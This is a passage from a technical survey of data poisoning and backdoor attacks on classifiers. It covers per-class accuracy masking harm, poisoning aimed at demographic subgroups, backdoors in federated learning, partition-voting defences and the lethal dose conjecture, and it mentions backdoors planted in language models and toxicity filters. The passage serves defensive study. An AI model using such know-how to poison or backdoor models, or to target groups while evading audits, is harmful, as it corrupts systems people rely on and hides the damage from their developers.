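Overall accuracy is $\sum_c w_c A_c$, where $w_c$ is class $c$'s share of the test set and $A_c$ is the accuracy on that class. If one class loses $\delta$ points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy falls by $w_c\,\delta$. A 20-point fall in one class lowers the average by 2 points if there are ten equal classes, and by 0.2 points if there are a hundred. If a class that makes up 0.4% of the test set fails completely, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points, which is close to the 0.35-point range Chen and colleagues saw between repetitions of the same attack.

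Gains in one class can also cancel losses in another. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, call this cross-class compensation. If one class loses 20 points and another of the same size gains 20, the average accuracy does not change.

Giving every class equal weight solves only part of the problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* also reports macro-F1, which scores each class for missed and false detections and then averages the scores. Under the backdoor attack, macro-F1 often stayed near its unpoisoned level. One class could still have been seriously harmed, because averaging over ten classes reduces a loss in one of them to a tenth of its size.

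Looking at single classes brings a difficulty of its own, since each has few test images. With $n$ images, the standard error of a class's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A_c(1-A_c)}{n}}.$$

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a measured class accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points. With 100 classes, a few will look much worse after any retraining by chance. The worst-class figure from one training run therefore exaggerates the harm. A class that does badly across several seeds is much better evidence of harm.

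### A class that fails without the trigger

*Poisoned Acoustics* provides an analogy from outside image recognition. Dahme poisoned only 0.5% of the recordings used to train a sound classifier, but that was about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. The classifier mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars, with or without the trigger, while its overall accuracy was 87.44%, compared with 87.6% without poison.

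The trigger made no difference, so the attack amounts to label corruption rather than a hidden backdoor, and a test on ordinary trucks would expose it immediately. Dahme lists per-class accuracy as a check that catches false labels but not backdoors, though in this experiment it would have caught both.

Dahme argues that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. But about 134 of the 182 kept their labels, so "truck" would still be the likelier label, by almost three to one, for a recording that sounds like a truck and nothing else. Near-total failure suggests that the network already had trouble telling trucks from cars, which adds to the doubts about the reported baseline of about 0%. The test sample was probably also small, since 94.87% matches 37 errors in 39 recordings.

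Dahme also states that an attack on a class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, whatever the network or method. This bound holds for errors on that class, but the total loss can be larger if the false labels also cause mistakes in other classes.

### Harm to a chosen group

Poisoning can harm some classes more than others by accident, as with the speed-limit signs in *BadNets* and the target class in clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. In other attacks, the attacker intends this uneven harm.

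*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who wants a model to fail on one kind of input and work normally on everything else. The attacker adds training examples that resemble the chosen group but carry a wrong label. The model then makes mistakes on ordinary members of that group, with no trigger needed. *Target damage* is the resulting rise in the error rate within the group, and *collateral damage* is the rise outside it.

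In one experiment, researchers divided CIFAR-10 into 100 groups of similar images and attacked a large pretrained network that was 86.3% accurate without poison. Adding 126 poisoned images, about 0.5% of the training set, lowered accuracy in one group by 74 percentage points. When the researchers added as many poisoned images as the targeted group contained, accuracy in the five worst-hit groups fell by an average of 61.6 points. These were the most successful of many attacks, so accuracy in a typical group would fall less.

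Outside those five groups, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on average. Each group is roughly 1% of the data, so a 62-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points. Most of the drop a developer could notice therefore came from small losses for everyone else, and the developer could infer little from its size about how much accuracy the chosen group lost.

Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies faces as male or female, choosing groups by age and race. Accuracy for people over 60 in the dataset's Latino and Middle Eastern category fell from 100% to 60%. For white people aged 30 to 45, it fell by 15.2 points. The 40-point loss was the same at all three poisoning levels, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of people from the older group, so the exact figure is unreliable. The network received only pixels, not age or race, so it must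 have learned features that separate these groups for the attack to single them out.

Later attacks make the unfairness harder to find. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes poisoning that increases the disparity between groups while maintaining overall performance. In *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024), a backdoor in a filter for toxic comments worked on 91.1% of triggered comments about Jewish topics and 21.8% of other triggered comments. Without the trigger, the accuracy gap between the groups was 3.15 points, compared with 2.67 in the unpoisoned model. A fairness audit on ordinary inputs would miss such a backdoor, because the large disparity appears only with the trigger. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) extends the idea to models that process both images and text.

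### Why some groups are easier to harm

Jagielski and colleagues proved that small groups are easy to attack when a learner decides about each group from that group's data alone. If the smallest group is a share $s$ of the $n$ training examples, fewer than $2sn$ poisoned examples are enough to attack it, with high probability. The attacker only has to match or outnumber the group's own examples, which takes fewer poisoned examples when the group is smaller.

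Experiments with linear classifiers do not show the same pattern. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) measured how much poisoned data it took to make a classifier get at least half of a group wrong. The experiments used 1,430 artificial two-class datasets and a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Neither a group's size nor the classifier's accuracy on it before the attack predicted its vulnerability well.

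The measure that did was the difference in loss between two classifiers:

$$\Delta L=\min_{h\in H_G}L(h;S)-L(h_0;S).$$

$S$ is the clean training data, $h_0$ is the classifier trained without poison, and $H_G$ is a set of candidate classifiers that misclassify at least half of the group $G$. If $\Delta L$ is small, a classifier can misclassify the group and still fit the rest of the data almost as well as $h_0$ does. If $\Delta L$ is large, misclassifying the group worsens the fit to the clean examples around it, so the attacker needs more poison to outweigh them.

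Nearly every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the groups differed much more when the classes were well separated. In one well-separated dataset, the poison needed to attack a group ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set. Even two groups of similar size that the unpoisoned classifier classified perfectly could require very different amounts.

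In the census data, it is hard to guess which people are at risk. Rose and colleagues compared two groups of women in clerical jobs, one listed as "not in family" and the other as "unmarried". The groups were of similar size, and the unpoisoned classifier was right about everyone in both. Attacking the "not in family" group took poison equal to 7% of the training set (roughly 1,100 examples), compared with only 2% (roughly 310) for the "unmarried" group.

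The theorem and these experiments are compatible because a linear classifier draws one boundary for all groups and cannot decide about each separately. A large neural network may come closer to the learner in the theorem. Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks on CIFAR-10 did almost twice as much target damage to a large network as to a small one, and suggest that larger models learn boundaries more specific to each group. If so, small groups could be at greater risk in large networks, but the linear experiments cannot show this. Rose and colleagues also excluded classifiers that must satisfy fairness criteria such as equalized odds, though other researchers have attacked such classifiers directly.

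### Classes the attacker never poisoned

A backdoor can also spread to source classes that the attacker left alone. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) added 1,000 triggered pictures of automobiles, labelled as trucks, to CIFAR-10. They trained 25 networks with a trigger of four altered pixels and 25 with a faint pattern over the whole image. The four-pixel trigger worked on 97.8% of automobiles, with clean accuracy of 91.3%. The faint pattern worked on 97.4%, with clean accuracy of 91.2%. Clean accuracy without poisoning was 91.5%.

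They then added the triggers to test images from the other eight classes. Many of the networks also classified a large share of the images from some of these classes as "truck", although no training image from these classes had carried the trigger. Xiang and colleagues call these errors on triggered images collateral damage, the same term Jagielski and colleagues use for errors on ordinary images. Xiang and colleagues attribute the errors to some classes resembling the source class, so that the network does not learn to limit the trigger's effect to automobiles. The faint pattern changed each pixel by only about half a percent of its range, so it is unlikely to have caused such errors in a network without a backdoor.

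The one-to-one attacks of Truong and colleagues also carried over partly to other classes, which is a reason to report the ASR for each source class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports this collateral damage separately for attacks with one or several source classes. The damage was much lower for attacks that add clean poison at the same rate as dirty-label poison.

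Exposure also varies with the target class. *IU* (2026) tested a universal backdoor with 1,000 possible targets. The ASR was above 90% for about 800 of them and below 50% for fewer than 50.

### Class-by-class results after a defence

There is little direct evidence on how a backdoor changes an image classifier's clean accuracy class by class. Song and colleagues report the most detailed recent results, but they measured the harm done by *repairing* a backdoored network. For each attack, they tried up to six repair methods, using 5% of the training data, which was known to be clean. For each method, they picked the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 10%, and only then compared each class's accuracy before and after the repair. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, averaged over up to three repairs of the same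 network.

| Dataset and attack | Repair method | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss, worst-hit fifth of classes | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | ANP | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-100, IAB | D3 | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
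| Traffic signs, IAB | I-BAU | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

The 52-point loss accounts for only about half a point of the fall in overall accuracy. It occurred in the target class, which was the worst hit in all three repairs, so chance cannot explain it. ANP removes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, and some of the neurons that carried the backdoor probably also helped the network recognise the target class. Other repairs produced losses of around 10 points in the worst of 100 classes, but these are much less certain because each class has only 100 test images.

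The target class was never the worst-hit class in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method. When Song and colleagues repaired traffic-sign networks that had a WaNet backdoor, the target class lost no accuracy under any method, while the worst-hit class lost between 5 and 16 points. Different methods also harmed different classes. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of classes that both methods harmed badly by the number that at least one did. The median was 0.22, compared with roughly 0.1 for classes drawn at random, so a developer can't rely on a fixed list of vulnerable classes.

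A defence need not hurt some classes much more than others. Zhu and colleagues compared per-class accuracy under their side-branch defence with that of unpoisoned networks, on CIFAR-10 and on traffic-sign data whose classes differ in size. They found only minor decreases in some classes. They explain this by saying that the small side branch cannot learn the rare signs, so the main network learns them.

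Neither experiment isolates how poisoning affects accuracy on each class in an undefended network. The figures for undefended networks mostly concern the target class, so uneven accuracy losses among the other classes could easily have gone unnoticed.

Defences that delete suspicious images can harm small classes in a similar way, because a false-positive rate is an average too. At an imbalance ratio of 200, a tail class in the CIFAR-10 data that Lin and colleagues used has 25 of about 5,200 images. A defence that deleted the whole class would raise its overall false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

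Removing the poison does not necessarily help the group it targeted. Jagielski and colleagues tried activation clustering on the face classifier after an attack that had lowered one group's accuracy by 22.2 points. The defence found all the poison but removed 25.7% of the data in the process, and the group's accuracy was still 18.8 points lower than before the attack. Since no poison was left, the most likely cause is the loss of clean faces.

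## What happens when training data are divided among clients or models

Most of the attacks described so far target a single model trained on one pool of data. Developers can also divide the data into *partitions* and train on each one separately. Sometimes they must, because the data belong to people or companies that will not share them. In other cases, a defender divides the data so that each poisoned image can affect only one of many models.

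### Two budgets in federated learning

In *federated learning*, many participants, called clients, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some clients. Each client trains the model further on its own images and sends back the new parameters, which the server averages. The server never sees the images, so it cannot inspect them for poison.

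The attacker's budget has two parts, the fraction of clients the attacker controls and the fraction of images poisoned at each one. If every client has the same number of images, the overall poisoning rate is the product of the two. A 1% rate could mean that one client in 100 poisons all its images, or that ten in 100 each poison a tenth of theirs.

These budgets may have different effects, partly because the server usually picks clients at random. In *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation*, Hao, Hao and colleagues (2025) compromised 30 of 100 clients, and the server picked ten per round. All ten would be honest in only about 2% of rounds. With a single compromised client, all ten would be honest in 90% of rounds, and training in those rounds can weaken the backdoor.

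The standard averaging method, *FedAvg*, weights each client by its size. If $S$ is the set of clients in a round, $n_k$ the number of images at client $k$, $n$ the total for the round and $w_k$ the parameters that client $k$ returns, the new model is

$$w=\sum_{k\in S}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k .$$

If the server weights each client by its number of images when averaging, a client with 1,000 images has ten times the influence of one with 100. If every client took one training step on all its images, this average would equal one step on the pooled data, and a poisoned image would count the same at any client. If the server instead gave every client equal weight, an image at the small client would count ten times as much as one at the large client. In practice, clients take many steps between averages, so both statements are only approximate.

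The poison count is also a less complete measure here, because an attacker who controls a client can change both its images and the parameters it returns, which goes beyond the data-only threat model. This extra power does not always help much. When Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) multiplied the malicious parameters by 5 and by 10 in *Curse or Redemption?*, the ASR rose only slightly and clean accuracy fell.

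### How researchers make clients' data uneven

Clients rarely have the same mix of classes. One phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly pictures of cars. This differs from the class imbalance discussed earlier, because the combined dataset can still be balanced.

To imitate it, researchers usually draw each client's class proportions at random from a *Dirichlet distribution*. Its parameter $\alpha$ sets how evenly the classes are spread. With $K$ classes, the average probability that two images drawn at random from the same client belong to the same class is

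$$\frac{\alpha+1}{K\alpha+1}.$$

For ten classes, this is 92% at $\alpha=0.01$, where a typical client has little besides one class. It is 25% at $\alpha=0.5$, 18% at $\alpha=1$ and 10.1% at $\alpha=100$, which is almost the 10% of a perfectly even split. Smaller values of $\alpha$ mean more uneven data. Some researchers instead use the distribution to divide each class among the clients, which also makes the clients' datasets unequal in size and so changes the clients' weights in the average.

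### Does uneven data help the attacker?

Zawad and colleagues first found that backdoors become less effective as data are divided more unevenly among clients. They controlled unevenness by limiting the number of classes each client held, and tested CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and tweets. Half the clients in each round were malicious and poisoned half the images or tweets in every batch, or about a quarter of all the training data. Over ten runs at each level of unevenness, the median attack success rate (ASR) fell and the results varied more as clients held fewer classes. They suggest that a client with few classes learns the features of those classes so strongly that they outweigh the trigger.

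Another explanation is that the attacker's own data became less varied. The limit on classes applied to malicious clients too, and Sun and colleagues had found that triggers work less well when the poisoned images come from fewer classes. A second experiment by Zawad and colleagues supports this. They left the honest clients unchanged and gave the malicious ones 25 different mixes of classes, and the ASR changed considerably from mix to mix. It was generally higher when the attacker's mix was close to that of the whole dataset, as measured by

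$$\chi^2=\sum_{i}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ in the attacker's data and $E_i$ its frequency in the whole training set. Some attacks with a close match even outperformed attacks with more poison and a worse match. This may be why Zawad and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they varied the number of malicious clients and poisoned images without controlling the mix.

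The same number of poisoned images also had a larger effect if a client processed them last, just before returning its parameters, and this advantage grew as the data became more uneven. One such attack poisoned only 0.2% of the training data. Zawad and colleagues therefore concluded that uneven data are more of a danger than a protection, despite their first result. As a defence, they had the server briefly train each returned model on its own evenly mixed dataset. This lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 26%, but the server's dataset had to be a tenth the size of the whole training set.

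Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, found that uneven data made their attack easier from the start. Their attacker optimises the trigger and also changes some of the model's parameters directly. The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and all of them took part in every round. As $\alpha$ fell, making the data more uneven, the ASR rose and clean accuracy dropped on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

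Hao and colleagues compared an even split of CIFAR-10 with an uneven Dirichlet split ($\alpha=0.5$). Their attack makes a separate trigger for each of the ten classes and leaves the labels correct. With the uneven split, average ASR rose from 88.83% to 93.69% and clean accuracy fell from 89.87% to 86.70%. ASR rose for nine of the ten target classes, by up to 13 points, and fell slightly for the other.

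The triggers would have achieved much of this success without poisoning. Hao and colleagues optimised them on the shared model before poisoning began, and the same triggers had an average ASR of 77.39% on a model trained without any poison. They report this baseline only for the even split, not the uneven one. The less accurate model might be easier to fool, in which case the 4.86 points would be weak evidence of how well it learned the backdoor.

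*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest range of conditions. It used thousands of clients, values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100, and attackers who controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the clients. For ordinary data poisoning on a collection of tweets, the ASR changed only modestly across this range. Lai and colleagues also tested a coordinated attack in which all the malicious clients steer the shared model towards one backdoored model that they trained beforehand. Its ASR was 83.33% at $\alpha=0.01$ and 79.89% at $\alpha=100$. With one of the three federated training methods, the ASR instead rose slightly as $\alpha$ increased.

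| Experiment | Malicious clients | What the attacker changes | ASR on more uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zawad and colleagues | Half of each round | Data | Lower and less stable |
| Fang and Chen | 1 of 10 | Data, trigger and some parameters | Higher |
| Hao and colleagues | 30 of 100 | Data, with optimised triggers | 4.86 points higher |
| Lai and colleagues, data poisoning | 0.1% or 1% | Data | Modest changes |
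| Lai and colleagues, coordinated attack | 1% | Returned parameters | 3.44 points higher |

### What could explain the disagreement

Lai and colleagues offer the best explanation, because they ran both kinds of attack in the same setting. When clients have very different data, their updates to the model point in different directions and partly cancel out when averaged. This also happens to malicious clients that only poison their data, so uneven data weaken both honest and malicious updates. When malicious clients all push towards the same target model, their updates stay aligned, so averaging weakens them less than it weakens the honest updates.

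They also derived how many malicious clients a coordinated attack needs in one round if the honest updates work against it:

$$\frac{\text{malicious clients}}{\text{all clients}}\ \ge\ \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the angle, in radians, between an honest update and the direction opposite the attack. Each malicious client multiplies its update by a random factor between $a$ and $b$. With $a=0.9$ and $b=1$, the attacker needs 51% of the clients if all honest updates point directly opposite the attack, 34% if they are 57 degrees from that direction, and 5% if they are 79 degrees from it. "Success" in this formula means only that the shared model moves closer to the attacker's, so the formula does not predict an ASR.

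This account fits the table. The two attacks that used poisoned data without an optimised trigger showed no clear benefit from uneven data, while the other three did better. But the attacks also differ in trigger, dataset, number of clients and measure of unevenness, so the table can't establish the cause.

The way ASR was measured adds further doubt. Lai and colleagues include test images and tweets that already belong to the target class, which can inflate ASR considerably for tweets because they have only two classes. ASR also depends on when it is measured. In Fang and Chen's attack on CIFAR-10, with four malicious clients out of 100, ASR was 12% after 25 rounds, 34% after 50 and 75% after 100, and it was still rising. A higher ASR at a given round could therefore mean that a backdoor formed sooner, even if it is no stronger in the end.

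A better test would vary the honest clients' data while keeping the malicious clients' data fixed, then do the reverse, and train an unpoisoned model for every split. None of the four papers reports all of this.

Averages over clients also hide differences. In one experiment with handwritten characters, Lai and colleagues ranked honest clients by the sum of their clean accuracy and ASR. The ASR was 98.49% for the top 1% of clients and 31.60% for the bottom half. Some of that gap is inevitable, because ASR was part of the ranking. But the top clients' class mixes were also the most similar to the attacker's, so a client can be at greater risk merely because its data resemble those of a malicious one.

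### Separate models that vote

Federated averaging combines all the partitions in one model, so poison at one client can affect every client. The defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead divides the training set into $k$ parts that share no images, trains a separate model on each part and classifies each test image by a vote among the models.

A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on the image's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding an image therefore never moves another image to a different part. The added image changes only one part, so it affects at most one model and that model's vote.

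Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by 100 votes. A poisoned image can at worst switch one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The prediction therefore survives 49 insertions, and a 50th produces a tie. If $v_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the guaranteed tolerance is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\bigl(v_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

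The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ comes before $c$ in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because DPA breaks ties in favour of the earlier class. The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like. Inserting or removing an image counts as one change. Altering an image counts as two, because the original may disappear from one part and the new version appear in another.

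At least half of the test images had a guarantee against nine changes on CIFAR-10, 20 on German traffic signs and over 500 on MNIST. Nine changes correspond to only four altered images. Most of the attacks described earlier need more than that, though the checkerboard attack of Yang and colleagues often worked with one. Levine and Feizi obtained larger guarantees against attackers who can change only labels. In that version of the defense, every model trains on all the images but receives labels only for its own part. At least half of the CIFAR-10 test images then had a guarantee against more than 300 false labels.

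These figures are for ordinary test images. To protect against a backdoor, the guarantee has to hold for images with the trigger, and even then it only preserves the answer the unpoisoned models would have given. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) therefore add the condition that the trigger must not already work without poison. The optimised triggers of Hao and colleagues, which have a 77% success rate without poison, would fail that condition on most images.

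The formula is also pessimistic, since it counts a model as compromised if its part contains even one poisoned image. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested how much better voting does in practice. The attack altered 10% of a language model's preference data (examples of which answers people prefer) to promote chosen topics and names. All 20 parts would almost certainly contain some poison, so the formula gives no guarantee. Yet at the lower of two randomness settings, replacing a single model with a vote of 20 cut attack success from 36% to 1.5% on one target, from 24% to 1.6% on another, and from 9% to zero on a third.

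One possible reason is that a backdoor may need a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples. Splitting the data into 20 parts leaves the poisoning rate in each part about the same but divides the number of poisoned examples by 20. A total of 500 could be enough for one model but too few when each of 20 models receives about 25. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the smaller models also had fewer clean examples to train on.

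Other papers have refined the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image to train several models with overlapping data and proves better guarantees. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the internals of the individual models to measure their worst-case response to false labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the approach to networks of linked items, where one item can influence another.

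### The price of more parts

With $k$ models, a lead is at most $k$ votes, so the tolerance is at most $k/2$. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 1,000 images with 50 parts and about 200 with 250 parts. At some point the models become so inaccurate that clean accuracy falls and the leads shrink.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, because the computation in most layers grows with the square of their width. On a version of ImageNet with small images, training 16 such models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took 119 seconds instead of 15, though larger batches reduced the difference.

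Dividing the data harms rare classes the most. The long-tailed dataset described earlier has about 12,400 images, with 5,000 in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. If a defender divides it into 250 parts and trains one model on each, at most 50 models will see an image from the smallest class. Some of those images will fall in the same part, so the expected number is about 45. The other 205 or so models have no example of the class and will practically never vote for it.

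The 45 models with any rare images have only one or two each, alongside about 20 from the largest class. The rare class can still win if the other votes are scattered, but if it wins by 45 votes to 23, the guarantee covers only 11 changes. If the rare class resembles a common one, most of the other votes will probably go to that class, and the result will be wrong even without an attack.

A 1% budget of 124 poisoned images labelled as the rare class would reach about 98 parts, more than twice as many as the class's 50 clean images reach. A guarantee for "at least half of the test images" can hide this, just as average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one class.

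### The lethal dose conjecture

How much poison could *any* defence tolerate? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose an answer that depends on how hard the task is to learn. Let $n$ be the number of clean samples that the most efficient learner needs to classify a particular test input correctly, with some fixed probability. According to the conjecture, no defence that trains on $N$ samples can tolerate more than on the order of

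$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned samples. "On the order of" means up to a constant factor. For every learner, there should be an attack of about this size that makes it no more likely to give the right answer than random guessing.

If $N/n$ of $N$ samples are poisoned, a random selection of $n$ samples contains one poisoned sample on average. If a learner needs $n$ samples to learn the task, a random set of that size is therefore no longer reliably clean.

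A more formal argument compares two possible worlds in which the correct answer for the test input differs. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation distance* between their data, meaning the largest difference in any event's probability between the two worlds. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell the worlds apart, and that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing $\delta N$ samples on average. If $1/\delta$ samples are also enough to tell the worlds apart, the attack has size $N/n$.

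Two simple cases fit the conjecture exactly. In the first, $m$ different inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise them, and it needs on the order of $m$ samples to have likely seen the test input. That input appears about $N/m$ times in a training set of $N$ samples, and an attacker who relabels those copies leaves the learner no way to learn its correct label. In the second, $k$ groups of inputs are matched one-to-one with $k$ labels in an unknown way, as if a perfect feature extractor had already sorted the images. The number of samples needed and the poisoned share that defeats every learner both depend on $k$ as the conjecture predicts.

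The third case, normally distributed classes, is less conclusive. For $k$ classes, let $\Delta$ measure how much closer the test input is to its own class centre than to the next. Wang and colleagues prove that learning takes at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ samples and that poisoning a share of about $\Delta/k$ can defeat any learner. But when $\Delta$ is small, locating the centres precisely enough normally takes on the order of $k/\Delta^2$ samples. $N/n$ is then much smaller than the number of poisoned samples in their attack, so the proof does not establish the conjecture for inputs almost equally close to two classes. A learner based on medians might tolerate more poison there than the conjecture allows.

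The conjecture also has practical limits. It assumes that the attacker knows the clean data distribution and can both remove and insert samples, which is true of few real attackers. Nobody knows $n$ for photographs, and its value differs from one test image to the next.

It helps explain why rare classes are fragile. In the long-tailed example, suppose a learner needs ten images of a class to recognise it. The learner has to draw about 2,480 samples from the whole dataset to get ten images of the smallest class, so $N/n$ is 5. For the largest class it needs only about 25 samples, so $N/n$ is 500.

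### Ceilings for defences and thresholds for attacks

If the conjecture is right, DPA is close to the best possible defence, provided its models learn efficiently. Suppose each part has $n$ images, which makes $N/n$ parts, and the correct class leads by a fraction $M$ of the votes. The tolerance is then about

$$\frac{M}{2}\times\frac{N}{n}.$$

With 50,000 images in parts of 1,000 and a lead of 40% of the votes, the prediction tolerates ten changes to the training data. If each model needs half as many images, the data can be divided into twice as many parts, which doubles the tolerance. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the tolerance on CIFAR-10 by using better data augmentation, and more than tripled it on traffic signs, with similar accuracy in both cases.

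Nearest-neighbour defences, which classify an image by the labels of the most similar training images, seemed to be an exception. They had tolerated far more poison than DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable. But when Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbour method for the individual models in DPA, DPA tolerated about as much poison. The advantage therefore came from using a learner that needed less data.

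The conjecture is compatible with the finding of Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. $N/n$ is an upper limit on the amount of poison that the best defence could tolerate. For a fixed $n$, this limit grows in proportion to the dataset, so a hundred times as much data should allow a hundred times as much poison. Ordinary training can fail with far less, because all the poisoned samples act on the same model and nothing stops that model from learning a pattern that appears in a few hundred of them.

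A defender could use DPA to take advantage of the gap. If the parts stay at 1,000 images while the dataset grows from 50,000 to 5 million, the number of parts rises from 50 to 5,000, and the guaranteed tolerance rises a hundredfold. A fixed number of poisoned images would then affect a smaller share of the votes as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier theory by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, which suggests that defence is possible whenever the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the dataset.

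This would sacrifice clean accuracy because each model would still learn from only 1,000 images. A larger dataset would mostly increase tolerance to poison rather than improve image recognition.
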